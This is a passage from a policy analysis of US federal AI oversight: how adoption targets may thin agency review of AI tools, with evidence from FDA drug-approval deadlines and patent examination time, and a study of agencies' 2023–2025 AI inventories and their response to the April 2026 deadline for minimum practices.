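Public officials seldom receive a bonus for each tool they deploy, but Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argued that a model of pay still applies to government agencies. Congress can call an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing or cut its budget, and the president can dismiss its political appointees. These incentives are cruder than a wage, but they also tend to depend on results that outsiders can see. Biber concluded that agencies will systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. This can happen even when no industry has captured the agency and its officials agree with Congress.

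His main example is the US Forest Service, which must both produce timber and protect land and wildlife. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly opened areas it had previously closed to commercial logging. Congress responded in the Wilderness Act of 1964 by reserving decisions about wilderness areas for itself. But Biber also found that Congress had encouraged logging by asking for higher timber sales during the budget process. He therefore considered whether neglecting a secondary goal is a problem if the people in charge want it neglected. Likewise, if the White House knowingly prefers faster AI adoption to deeper review, thinner assessments are a policy choice, and the multitask model explains only the loss of depth that nobody intended.

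Biber compared several remedies. Congress can take a decision back from an agency, but it has little time to make such decisions itself. It can split the agency, but some goals are too closely connected to separate. It can let a second agency comment on the first agency's decisions, or block them. Or it can make the agency write down how its decisions would affect the neglected goal, as it did in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires an environmental impact statement before major federal actions.

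The environmental impact statement closely resembles the AI impact assessment. As of 2002, agencies produced about 500 full statements a year and about 50,000 shorter environmental assessments. Many of the smaller projects probably needed only the shorter assessment, but the figures suggest that agencies rarely use the most demanding procedure when a lighter one is available. Environmental groups can sue over a missing statement, whereas OMB's AI memorandum gives the public no such right.

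In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Carrigan tested how well agencies with conflicting roles perform. He studied "multiple-purpose regulators," which both regulate and carry out some other important function. He used scores from a White House system that rated nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. According to a review of the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he combined the scores of 1,062 programs into ratings for 144 agencies. Multiple-purpose regulators scored 32 percent lower than other regulators and 17 percent lower than agencies that did not regulate.

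These figures come from the executive branch grading its own programs, as Carrigan conceded. The comparison also can't rule out that Congress gives mixed duties to agencies with harder problems. Carrigan's later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same target. This left their staff less certain of the agency's priorities. A Chief AI Officer similarly has to both promote and restrain an agency's use of AI.

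Carrigan nevertheless rejected the popular conclusion that conflicting missions doom an agency and that Congress should split it. Two goals can conflict even when the work behind them overlaps. The people who build the ranking tool and the people who test it need the same records and knowledge of how investigators work, so separating them would slow both groups down. Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one organization with competing missions can do better than two when the tasks need coordination. He also argued that an agency's neglect of safety often begins with what politicians and the public ask of it.

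### Drug approvals near a deadline

The drug deadlines offer some of the best evidence on how speed requirements affect the quality of government review. Under the 1992 law, the FDA had to decide on nine out of ten applications within six months for priority drugs and twelve months for the rest. A 1997 law led to a ten-month limit for non-priority drugs. If the agency missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. The deadlines helped speed up approval. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

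Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a first study of the safety effects in March 2008. They found serious safety problems in 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline and in 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe label.

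The FDA objected within a day. It could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, few other drugs would be available for comparison.

Carpenter then corrected his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that he admitted the study had left out four or five black box warnings and charged that the FDA's own records had missed many too. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. That is three times the rate, down from nearly five times before the correction. The percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors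 in the records could noticeably change the result. The two sides also seem to have counted deadline approvals differently, since Carpenter placed only 88 of the 314 drugs in that group.

In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first tested whether the deadlines changed the timing of decisions. They used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the chance of approval in each month for a drug still under review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month under the first deadline and in the tenth month after the deadline moved. This shift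 is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching.

The effect on safety is less certain. The researchers compared 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, separating those approved in the last two months before a deadline from the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, the company's experience and the year. In the deadline group, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. That group also had more safety alerts. Withdrawals were rare, however, and the standard error for the withdrawal estimate implies a 95 percent range from about 1.5 to 32 times.

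The main alternative explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review, so they reach the deadline more often regardless of how reviewers respond to it. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by matching similar drugs and by comparing deadline approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. They reported consistent results, but acknowledged that an observational study cannot rule out every hidden difference between the groups.

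Carpenter and colleagues suggested that deadlines may have rushed the last steps of a review, when FDA staff settle the warnings on the label and may consult a committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, staff described too little time for debate and a rush to finish labels. Drugs approved in the years with deadlines were less likely to go before an outside committee than earlier drugs. There was weaker evidence that committees met less often for drugs approved just before a deadline, with a statistically significant result in only one of two analyses. Carpenter and colleagues also said an agency might hurry a decision to meet a deadline because everyone sees a missed deadline at once, while the harm from hurrying is uncertain and may take years to appear. They noted that faster access to medicines may still have made the deadlines worthwhile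 overall.

An agency that reviews its own AI also leaves some checks until late. The independent reviewer comments on a finished impact assessment, and training for the people who will use the tool comes close to launch. A manager with a launch date could cut both short. But the FDA judges products made by outside companies, so its reviewers have less stake in a particular drug than a program manager has in the fraud-ranking tool. Also unlike drug review, M-25-21 does not set a deadline for each AI tool, so the drug results are most relevant where a department sets its own launch dates.

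### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. They spend an average of about 19 hours on each application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. The Patent and Trademark Office cuts the time allotted per application by 10 to 15 percent with each promotion, and examiners at the highest rank get about half as long as those at the lowest.

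Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study the effect of review time. They followed individual examiners through a series of promotions instead of comparing senior examiners with junior ones, so any fixed trait of an examiner, such as a generous temperament, was the same before and after each promotion. After a promotion, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them.

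Experience could instead explain the result, because examiners gain it as they rise. A conference discussant of the study, writing on the patent law blog Written Description (2014), cited earlier research by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat finding that more experienced examiners grant more patents. But experience grows gradually, while allotted time drops on the day of the promotion, so a sudden change at that point is more likely to come from the lost time. A promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

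A second objection is that more patents do not necessarily mean more bad patents. Frakes and Wasserman inferred errors by assuming that examiners with enough time usually reach the right answer. Critics also dispute that bad patents are a serious problem. When Frakes and Wasserman made their case for more examination time to congressional staff, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) called the "bad patents" premise detrimental to the patent system, though it described the conclusion about time as "seemingly innocuous". The drug studies are less open to this objection because a drug's withdrawal is a more direct sign that something went wrong.

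Money affects patent decisions too. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the office grants more patents when it is short of funds, because it collects fees when it issues a patent and again when the owner renews it. In the Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, she and Frakes recommended removing this incentive as well as giving examiners more time. If they are right, extra hours would not fully protect a review whose sponsor gains from approval, such as a benefits agency's review of a ranking tool it is counting on for savings.

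The patent study is the closest match to the hours-per-review arithmetic, because the patent office cut the time for each file without changing the task. It also shows why the default decision matters. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it has to grant the patent. Under M-25-21, an agency has to complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact AI tool, which favors caution. But once the assessment exists, the reviewer has no veto, so lack of time favors deployment, as it favors granting a patent.

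### Separating promotion from safety

Congress and the executive branch have sometimes responded to this kind of conflict by splitting an agency. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After years of complaints that its safety rules were too weak, Congress abolished it in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a research and development agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion.

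In aviation, Congress left both duties with one agency for much longer. When Biber wrote in 2009, the law still required the Federal Aviation Administration to encourage both the development of civil aviation and its safety. He cited the agency as an example of an unresolved conflict between growth and caution.

Offshore drilling is the most instructive case because Carrigan examined whether combining duties in one agency had caused the failure. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and several million barrels of oil escaped. About a month later the department announced that it would break up the service, and by October 2011 it had created separate bodies for revenue, safety and leasing.

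According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan doubted that revenue collection had corrupted safety regulation. The service ran its revenue work from Colorado and most of its regulation from offices near the Gulf. The worst scandals, involving gifts from companies and sexual relationships with their employees, mostly concerned the revenue unit. The two sides also had trouble sharing production data. This suggested to him that the separation had harmed revenue collection more than revenue collection had harmed safety.

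He was more critical of the link between leasing and safety. The staff who oversaw drilling worked closely with those who leased the seabed, and he found that this made it easier to put energy development ahead of safety, according to a review of his book by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. But he traced the neglect to fifteen years of political and public pressure for more oil and gas. Congress had also favored the revenue side in the service's budget.

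Carrigan mostly blames outside pressure rather than organizational structure, and a mandate to adopt AI is a form of outside pressure. An agency could move its AI reviewers into a separate office and still face White House pressure to approve tools quickly. Separation would give the reviewers a clearer job and perhaps more courage to object. But it would also take them further from the people who understand the tool, and it would not give them a veto or more time for reviews.

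Self-review is in one respect harder than the nuclear, aviation and drilling cases. Those regulators supervised companies, which had their own lawyers, insurers and liability to consider, while a benefits agency that assesses its own ranking tool is both regulator and regulated. But the agency has full access to its own records and can stop using the tool at any time, whereas a drilling regulator depends heavily on what companies report.

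### What a direct test would require

The link from an adoption target to weaker AI review is an inference from related cases. None of these researchers gave an AI adoption target to some offices but not others and compared their reviews. Carpenter studied deadlines for decisions, and Frakes and Wasserman studied time per file. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* reported computer-simulated experiments on organizations with several performance goals.

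A department could test fairly cheaply whether speed targets weaken review. It could write files for ten imaginary AI tools and plant known defects in them, such as test data that leaves out rural claimants or an accuracy measure that hides false accusations. It would give the same files to two randomly chosen groups of trained reviewers, with the same number of hours to review them. It would tell one group that the department must deploy eight of the tools by the end of the quarter, and tell the other nothing about a target. It could then compare how many defects each group found and how many tools each group judged not to be high-impact.

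Because both groups would have identical files, a difference in p could not come from a different mix of tools. Equal hours would also separate the target's effect from that of a heavier workload. A second round with half the hours would measure the effect of workload, and a third could test whether an experienced reviewer with a good template makes up for the lost time. The experiment would miss the slower effects of real pressure from budgets, careers and the wish to please a superior. A department planning a real target could measure some of these effects by introducing the target in different bureaus on randomly chosen dates and having outsiders grade the assessments without knowing which bureaus already had one.

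## What three years of public AI inventories show

One way to check whether agencies review their AI less thoroughly under the 2025 rules is to follow the same tools from year to year. For the AI use case inventories, agencies answer a questionnaire about each use, including whether they have completed an impact assessment, though the inventories do not contain the assessments themselves. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked the entries for the same tools in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories and compared the answers. About one in six of the riskiest uses they followed left the top risk category between 2024 and 2025. It is harder to tell whether agencies also reviewed less, because OMB changed the questions and two departments account for most of the changed answers.

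### How many uses agencies report

OMB combines the agencies' lists into one file. The 2023 file had 710 entries and the 2025 file had 3,611. Two totals are in use for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies on December 17, 2024, the day after the filing deadline. By January 23, 2025, OMB's updated *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. Four late filers account for the difference of 376: the Justice Department (240 uses), the Transportation Department (66), the Education Department (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16). Justice classified 124 of its uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, which raised the government's total for those categories from 227 to 351.

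The growth rate depends heavily on which total is used as the baseline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave an increase of 105 percent, which is measured from the earlier total and therefore counts the late filers' existing tools as new. The increase from 2,133 is 69 percent, the figure given in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

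Even 69 percent probably overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to research projects the agency had not reported before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51 percent. The inventory also includes tools that agencies are still developing and, for one year, tools they have retired. But it leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and, according to Brookings, AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

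| | All uses, 2024 | All uses, 2025 | Rights- or safety-impacting, 2024 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | 145 | 215 |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | 124 | 114 |
| All other agencies | 1,664 | 2,930 | 82 | 116 |
| Total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 351 | 445 |

Government Executive reported 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and FedScoop reported 114 at Justice. Together the two departments hold about three quarters of the total. Most of VA's riskiest uses in 2024 were in its health service. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reports a department spokesperson's statement that many of VA's AI tools were medical devices already cleared by the FDA. A hospital system naturally has many such tools, but the Department of Health and Human Services put only four of its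 271 uses in 2024 in the risky categories.

The share of uses in the top category fell from 16.5 percent in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025. NASA's research projects, almost none of which are high-impact, explain about a third of the fall, so it doesn't necessarily mean that agencies were avoiding the category. Generative AI may also have lowered the share, because many chatbots help employees write or search and play no part in decisions about the public. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports 282 generative AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier.

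The number of uses in the top category rose by 27 percent, while their share of the total fell. If staff hours for review stayed the same, agencies would have had about a fifth less time for each one. The inventories do not record staff hours, so they cannot show whether this happened.

### How far agencies got under the 2024 rules

Any decline after 2024 has to be measured against what agencies had achieved by then. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) reports that OMB extended Young's December 2024 deadline for 206 of the 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in the first count, or 91 percent. Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments. OMB considered why they had missed the deadline, how they would control the risks in the meantime, and whether turning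 off the AI would interrupt critical services. These figures predate the Justice Department's filing, so they exclude its 124 risky uses.

A month later, the federal chief information officer gave a more favorable account in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), reporting that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out.

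The two accounts are compatible, because a use needed an extension if it lacked even one safeguard. But if Martorana's percentages cover all 227 uses, at most 45 lacked an impact assessment and at most 68 lacked an independent evaluation. More than 90 extensions must then have covered only other safeguards, unless agencies reported unfinished work as complete.

Many answers were also missing in 2024, so agencies fell well short of full compliance under the risk-centered rules too. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* examined the same 227 uses. Agencies did not say who had built 60 of them, and they left blank the questions about source code access for 60 and training data documentation for 51. For at least 105 uses, they said they had no access to the source code. Justice, which filed later, skipped several required questions for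 every one of its uses.

### How the researchers matched the entries

The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and the numbers in 2023 and 2025 followed different formats. In 2025, 704 entries had no number. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required identification numbers in the reports to OMB but let agencies delete them from the public version.

Das and colleagues therefore matched entries mainly by name, always within the same agency. Identical or nearly identical titles gave them 1,162 matches between 2024 and 2025. For the remaining entries, they scored every possible pair from 0 to 1:

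score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

An algorithm then chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest combined score, and one of the researchers checked the 186 most plausible pairs by hand. He accepted 170, including "Taxpayer 90" paired with "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)", and rejected 16, including a climate change assessment tool paired with an asset assessment tool.

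Matching the 2024 and 2025 inventories linked 1,332 uses, or 62 percent of the 2024 entries and 37 percent of the 2025 entries. Only 150 uses could be followed through all three years. An unmatched entry may be a new or abandoned tool, but the agency may also have renamed it, split it or merged it with another.

The matches give some idea of how tools move toward deployment. Of 543 uses that agencies were still developing or buying in 2024, a year later they had fully deployed 75 and retired 128. The length of an inventory is therefore a poor measure of how much AI the agencies are using.

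Das and colleagues compared answers only to questions that an agency had to answer in both years. Suppose the benefits agency reported an impact assessment for its fraud-ranking tool in 2024, then decided that the tool was not high-impact and left the field blank in 2025. Counting the blank as a concealed answer would be a mistake, because it would follow from the new classification. The researchers used OMB's instructions to work out which questions agencies had to answer for each entry. They could not do this for 2023, because OMB had published no guide to that year's fields.

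This restriction makes the comparison fairer but leaves some very small samples. Agencies had to report in both years how they had obtained the tool for 548 matched uses, but they had to report on an impact assessment in both years for only 26, partly because in 2025 OMB asked the risk questions only about high-impact tools in full deployment.

The study also has limits that a larger sample would not fix. The researchers read what agencies wrote about their tools and did not observe how staff used or reviewed them. They set the matching thresholds themselves because no standard test exists for this kind of data. Their close reading covered only the riskier uses, and they did not calculate how often independent readers would have agreed on the themes.

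According to Das and colleagues, Lurie and colleagues had already matched 2024 entries to 2025 entries in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026). Lurie and colleagues compared the inventory with the public notices agencies publish about their systems of personal records and with agencies' public requests to collect information from the public. They too found it hard to follow a tool over time, because it had no permanent identifier, agencies described their uses at different levels of detail, and the inventory appeared only once a year.

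### The questions OMB removed

The public file had 62 fields in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Some of the missing fields only held explanations of "other" answers. But OMB also removed questions about how agencies protect the public, and not all of these removals follow from the new rules.

| Question asked in 2024 but not in 2025 | Related duty under M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| How does the agency notify people who deal with an AI-enabled service? | Dropped, except in pilots |
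| Can people opt out in favor of a human? | Dropped, except in pilots |
| What has the agency done to find and reduce disparities between demographic groups? | Reduced |
| Has the agency requested an extension? | Vought offered no extensions |
| Can the AI take a significant action without direct human involvement? | Human oversight still required |
| Is documentation of the tool's performance and intended use available for review? | Testing and impact assessment still required |

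OMB had less reason to ask about notifying people once Vought had dropped the duty to do so, but the duty behind the question about human involvement survived. More than 60 percent of the 2024 answers to that question were "no". OMB did add a question on whether the tool has a fail-safe, but that does not establish whether a person reviews the tool's output before it affects the claimant. On the documentation question, only 17 percent of entries had reported complete documentation, while 32 percent reported limited documentation and 16 percent none.

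OMB also began requiring agencies to say whether they had trained the operators of high-impact tools, and to explain why any use that was presumed high-impact did not belong in the category. Agencies now had to choose the AI technique from a fixed list, whereas in 2023 they had described it in their own words. The share of entries naming a technique rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 99 percent in 2025, though an answer such as "computer vision" gives less detail than some of the earlier descriptions.

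Common commercial tools mostly moved to a separate list, where 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. An agency that uses Copilot to summarize reports in many offices can now report this once, unless the use is high-impact. This saves a lot of repetitive paperwork, but the list has no questions about what data these tools handle or who oversees them.

### Uses that left the top category

Of the 272 matched uses that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, agencies classed 228 as high-impact in 2025 and removed the other 44 from the top category.

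| 2024 classification | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact but found not to be | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting (102) | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety-impacting (17) | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both (153) | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

OMB's form asked agencies for a written justification when they decided that a use presumed high-impact was not, which applied to 16 of the 44 uses. OMB did not ask for one when agencies marked a use "not high-impact" directly, as they did for the other 28. Eighteen of those 28 entries gave no reason, including all of VA's, which the form's rules allowed.

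Brookings independently matched entries by agency and name and got a similar result. In its smaller sample, 175 uses kept the top classification, 32 lost it and eight gained it. The share of risky uses that lost the classification, about 15 percent, does not depend much on the matching method.

The reason for the moves is less clear. The multitask model predicts that busy agencies will move tools out of the category that needs the most work, and far more uses did leave that category than entered it. But Vought had also narrowed the list of presumed uses, so some tools would have left however much time officials had. Some moves may have had nothing to do with the new rules. When the Justice Department published its 2024 list under Young's memorandum, its *AI Inventory* (2025) page already said it would reassess its classifications on a rolling basis. The 44 uses that went from "neither" to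 "presumed high-impact but found not to be" are slight evidence in the agencies' favor, since the 2025 form required them to give a reason.

Those reasons were often thin. Das and colleagues found 110 uses in the presumed-but-not category. Agencies gave a justification for 109 of them, but these contained only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, restating OMB's definition and saying that the tool does not meet it. One of the 32 was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial database search tool. The department classified Accurint as rights-impacting in 2024 but placed it outside the top category in 2025, although its description of the tool's outputs had not changed.

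The department may have assessed each tool individually, despite repeating the same sentence, and kept fuller findings in its own files. Other agencies gave more specific reasons. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that analysts could use one tool's results only as investigative leads, and that travelers could decline facial matching at airline check-in. Several Energy Department entries said that officials had not yet determined the impact because the tool was still in development, which is a reason to postpone the decision but doesn't establish that the tool is low-risk.

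Agencies also labeled similar tools differently. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. VA kept the Vivid iq ultrasound system in the top category but removed other Vivid models with the same reported output. Nothing in either department's entries accounts for these differences.

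Das and colleagues also looked at tools that score, rank or flag cases for staff to examine, which would include the fraud-ranking tool. Agencies classed almost half of them as high-impact. The phrase "principal basis" is evidently loose enough that agencies can classify the same kind of tool either way.

### Answers that appeared and disappeared

When an agency had to answer the same question about an AI use in both years, Das and colleagues counted a gain if a blank became an answer and a loss if an answer became a blank. Some of the comparisons are approximate because OMB had reworded several of the questions.

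| Subject of the question | Uses required to answer in both years | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agency developed or bought the tool | 548 | 116 | 5 |
| Use of personal information | 485 | 102 | 90 |
| Description of the data | 548 | 140 | 46 |
| Security authorization | 548 | 110 | 89 |
| Impact assessment | 26 | 0 | 9 |
| Independent review | 26 | 0 | 9 |
| Monitoring | 26 | 1 | 9 |
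| Appeals | 26 | 1 | 9 |

The lost answers about impact assessments are weak evidence that agencies assessed less. All 26 entries had an answer in 2024, so none could have gained one. An answer could also be "no", so losing one does not necessarily mean an assessment was lost. The 26 uses are a small part of the 228 that kept the top classification.

On the first four subjects in the table, the Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the new answers and VA accounted for 84 percent of the lost ones. Justice left the question about personal information blank for all its 2024 entries that had to answer it, and for none in 2025. VA answered it for nearly all its uses in 2024, but for none of the 159 that had to answer in 2025. The change at VA more likely came from a department-wide choice about how to complete or publish the form than from 159 program managers separately deciding to stop answering.

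The same two departments shape the figures on high-impact tools in full deployment, so the government-wide percentages are a poor guide to a typical agency. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of these tools, or 44.9 percent, and 94 of the 102 belonged to VA. Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1 percent of the tools. VA left that question blank for all its tools, while Justice reported that training was in progress for every one of its own.

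A completed field can also contain little information. In many of its entries, the Justice Department answered each question about safeguards without describing any risk or test, saying instead that the person responsible for the tool had relied on the department's AI governance practices.

VA's press secretary told MeriTalk that the 2025 inventory showed "stronger governance". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and co-authored the Lurie study, told FedScoop that VA might be taking as much care as before and just publishing less about it, but that the missing detail gave her much less confidence. In 2024, for example, VA's entry for its Care Assessment Needs Score listed the patient data the model used and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age, and socioeconomic status among its inputs. In 2025 VA left those fields blank, with no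 sign that the model had changed.

A blank in an agency's inventory could mean that the work was unfinished but not yet late, because agencies had to publish their lists by January 28, 2026, more than two months before the deadline for documenting the minimum practices. OMB's instructions still required an answer about each deployed high-impact tool, and Brookings found that more than 85 percent of these entries lacked some required information. VA later filled in most of its missing answers.

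### What a missing answer can mean

Suppose the benefits agency described its safeguards for the fraud-ranking tool in 2024, and some of those answers are missing in 2025. Four explanations are possible, and the public file would look much the same under each.

| Explanation | What happened to the ranking tool | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed question | OMB stopped asking whether claimants receive notice | Compare the two questionnaires |
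| Changed category | The agency decided that the ranking is not a principal basis for decisions | Match the entries and compare their classifications |
| Omission | The assessment exists, but staff left the field blank | Ask the agency, or wait for an update |
| Changed practice | The agency stopped monitoring the tool | Inspect the agency's files |

Only a changed practice directly shows less review. A changed category may lead to less review later, because the agency no longer has to apply the minimum practices or report on them. An omission hides the quality of the review from the public but does not necessarily affect it.

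Even a change from "yes" to "no" can be misleading. In 2024 the Interior Department said about three quarters of its matched uses had a security authorization. In 2025 it said 88 percent did not, and 52 uses had switched from yes to no. The department may have withdrawn dozens of authorizations, or it may have read the question differently. An authorization often covers a larger system that includes the AI, so both answers could be defensible.

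Das and colleagues recommended that OMB give each AI use a permanent public identifier, require a reason for every move into or out of the top category, and distinguish a blank answer from a pending update or a question that no longer applies. They also wanted agencies to report whether human reviewers have the time, training and authority to reject an AI output. The identifiers would require very little work because agencies already send them to OMB. OMB would only have to stop letting agencies delete them from the public file.

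## What agencies did when the April 2026 deadline came

In the inventories agencies published in January 2026, a missing answer about a tool's safeguards could mean that staff were still finishing the work. That was no longer a valid explanation after April 3, the date by which OMB expected each agency to have documented the minimum practices for every high-impact use and to stop any use that fell short. In its reporting guidance, OMB also told agencies to update their public inventories to reflect the deadline and to publish a summary of every active waiver.

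Reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the situation at 15 of them.

| Agency | What it had done in April 2026 | What was unfinished or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | How thorough the reviews were |
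| Labor | Reported all practices in place for its one high-impact use; paused or discontinued uses that fell short | How many uses it stopped |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; kept one high-impact use | Monitoring and independent review of that use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Took a records system out of the high-impact category | Some practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
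| Energy | Took both of its deployed high-impact uses out of the category | Its reasons |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory late; had stopped no uses | Which uses are high-impact |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses | Whether they had overlooked any |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply | Whether they had complied |

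### Agencies that filled in the answers

VA had the most to do. It had left questions about safeguards blank in January, but in April it answered OMB's nine questions about them for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also withdrew four tools from deployment, bringing the total to 94. That matches the number of deployed VA tools that Das and colleagues had found with no description of their potential impacts, so the department seems to have dealt with its whole backlog.

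VA published 810 answers, nine for each of 90 tools, within three months of the January inventory date. They are limited evidence of careful review, because only the question about potential impacts asks staff to write in their own words. For the others, staff choose from a list, and the choices include "in progress". VA may have reviewed the tools long before and published the results late, which is plausible because the FDA had already cleared many of them as medical devices. Or it may have rushed through dozens of reviews in February and March, and the public answers could look the same.

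NASA's case shows why an agency's assurances need checking against its inventory. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's updated inventory listed monitoring protocols as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. If staff were already using the tool, OMB's rules required NASA to stop until it had finished both. NASA also told FedScoop that it had completed impact assessments for all of its several hundred uses, which is more than the rules required, since it classed only one as high-impact. With so many to complete, most of those assessments were probably short.

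A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned none of its AI uses, but its April inventory listed a high-impact pilot as retired. The pilot may have ended as planned. The inventory gave no information about appeals for the two remaining high-impact uses, which could be lawful, since OMB requires an appeal only "when appropriate".

Labor made the clearest claim to full compliance. It said that no active use was noncompliant and that it had paused or discontinued any that had been. Its inventory now lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. Because Labor's previous inventory did not list risk levels, outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped several risky tools or never had many.

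These results compare fairly well with those at the December 2024 deadline, when OMB had to grant extensions for most of the riskier uses, though the comparison is rough. VA published answers for 90 uses under a memorandum that put adoption first but allowed no extensions. The fixed date may have influenced the department more than the policy's overall emphasis did. Agencies had also had more time; Anex-Ries told FedScoop that they had been working out how to apply such practices since March 2024.

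### Agencies that changed a label

Because OMB's nine questions cover only fully deployed high-impact uses, an agency that changes either label no longer has to answer them.

The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. It had no other deployed high-impact uses, so the deadline no longer applied to any of its tools. The change is probably right for Copilot for Microsoft 365, which drafts emails and summarizes documents, although the timing looks convenient. Copilot Studio is harder to classify because people use it to build chatbots, and one of those chatbots could play a large part in a decision even if Copilot Studio itself does not. Like Copilot for Microsoft 365, the Environmental Protection Agency's records system seems unlikely to be used to decide anyone's rights or safety.

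Before the deadline, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact and listed both as pre-deployment, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* On paper, the largest inventory in the government therefore contained no tool that had to meet the minimum practices by April 3.

HHS had classed four uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, and none kept a top classification. One extracts information from government notices about parents separated from their children at the border. HHS wrote that the tool only pulls out key data points, so its output is not a principal basis for a decision. Another was meant to work through a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024 HHS wrote that this tool would recommend which reports to handle first,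 but it left that out of a very similar entry in 2025. The lower classification makes sense if the department dropped that function, but if it only dropped the sentence, an AI ranking could still delay a report about a child's safety.

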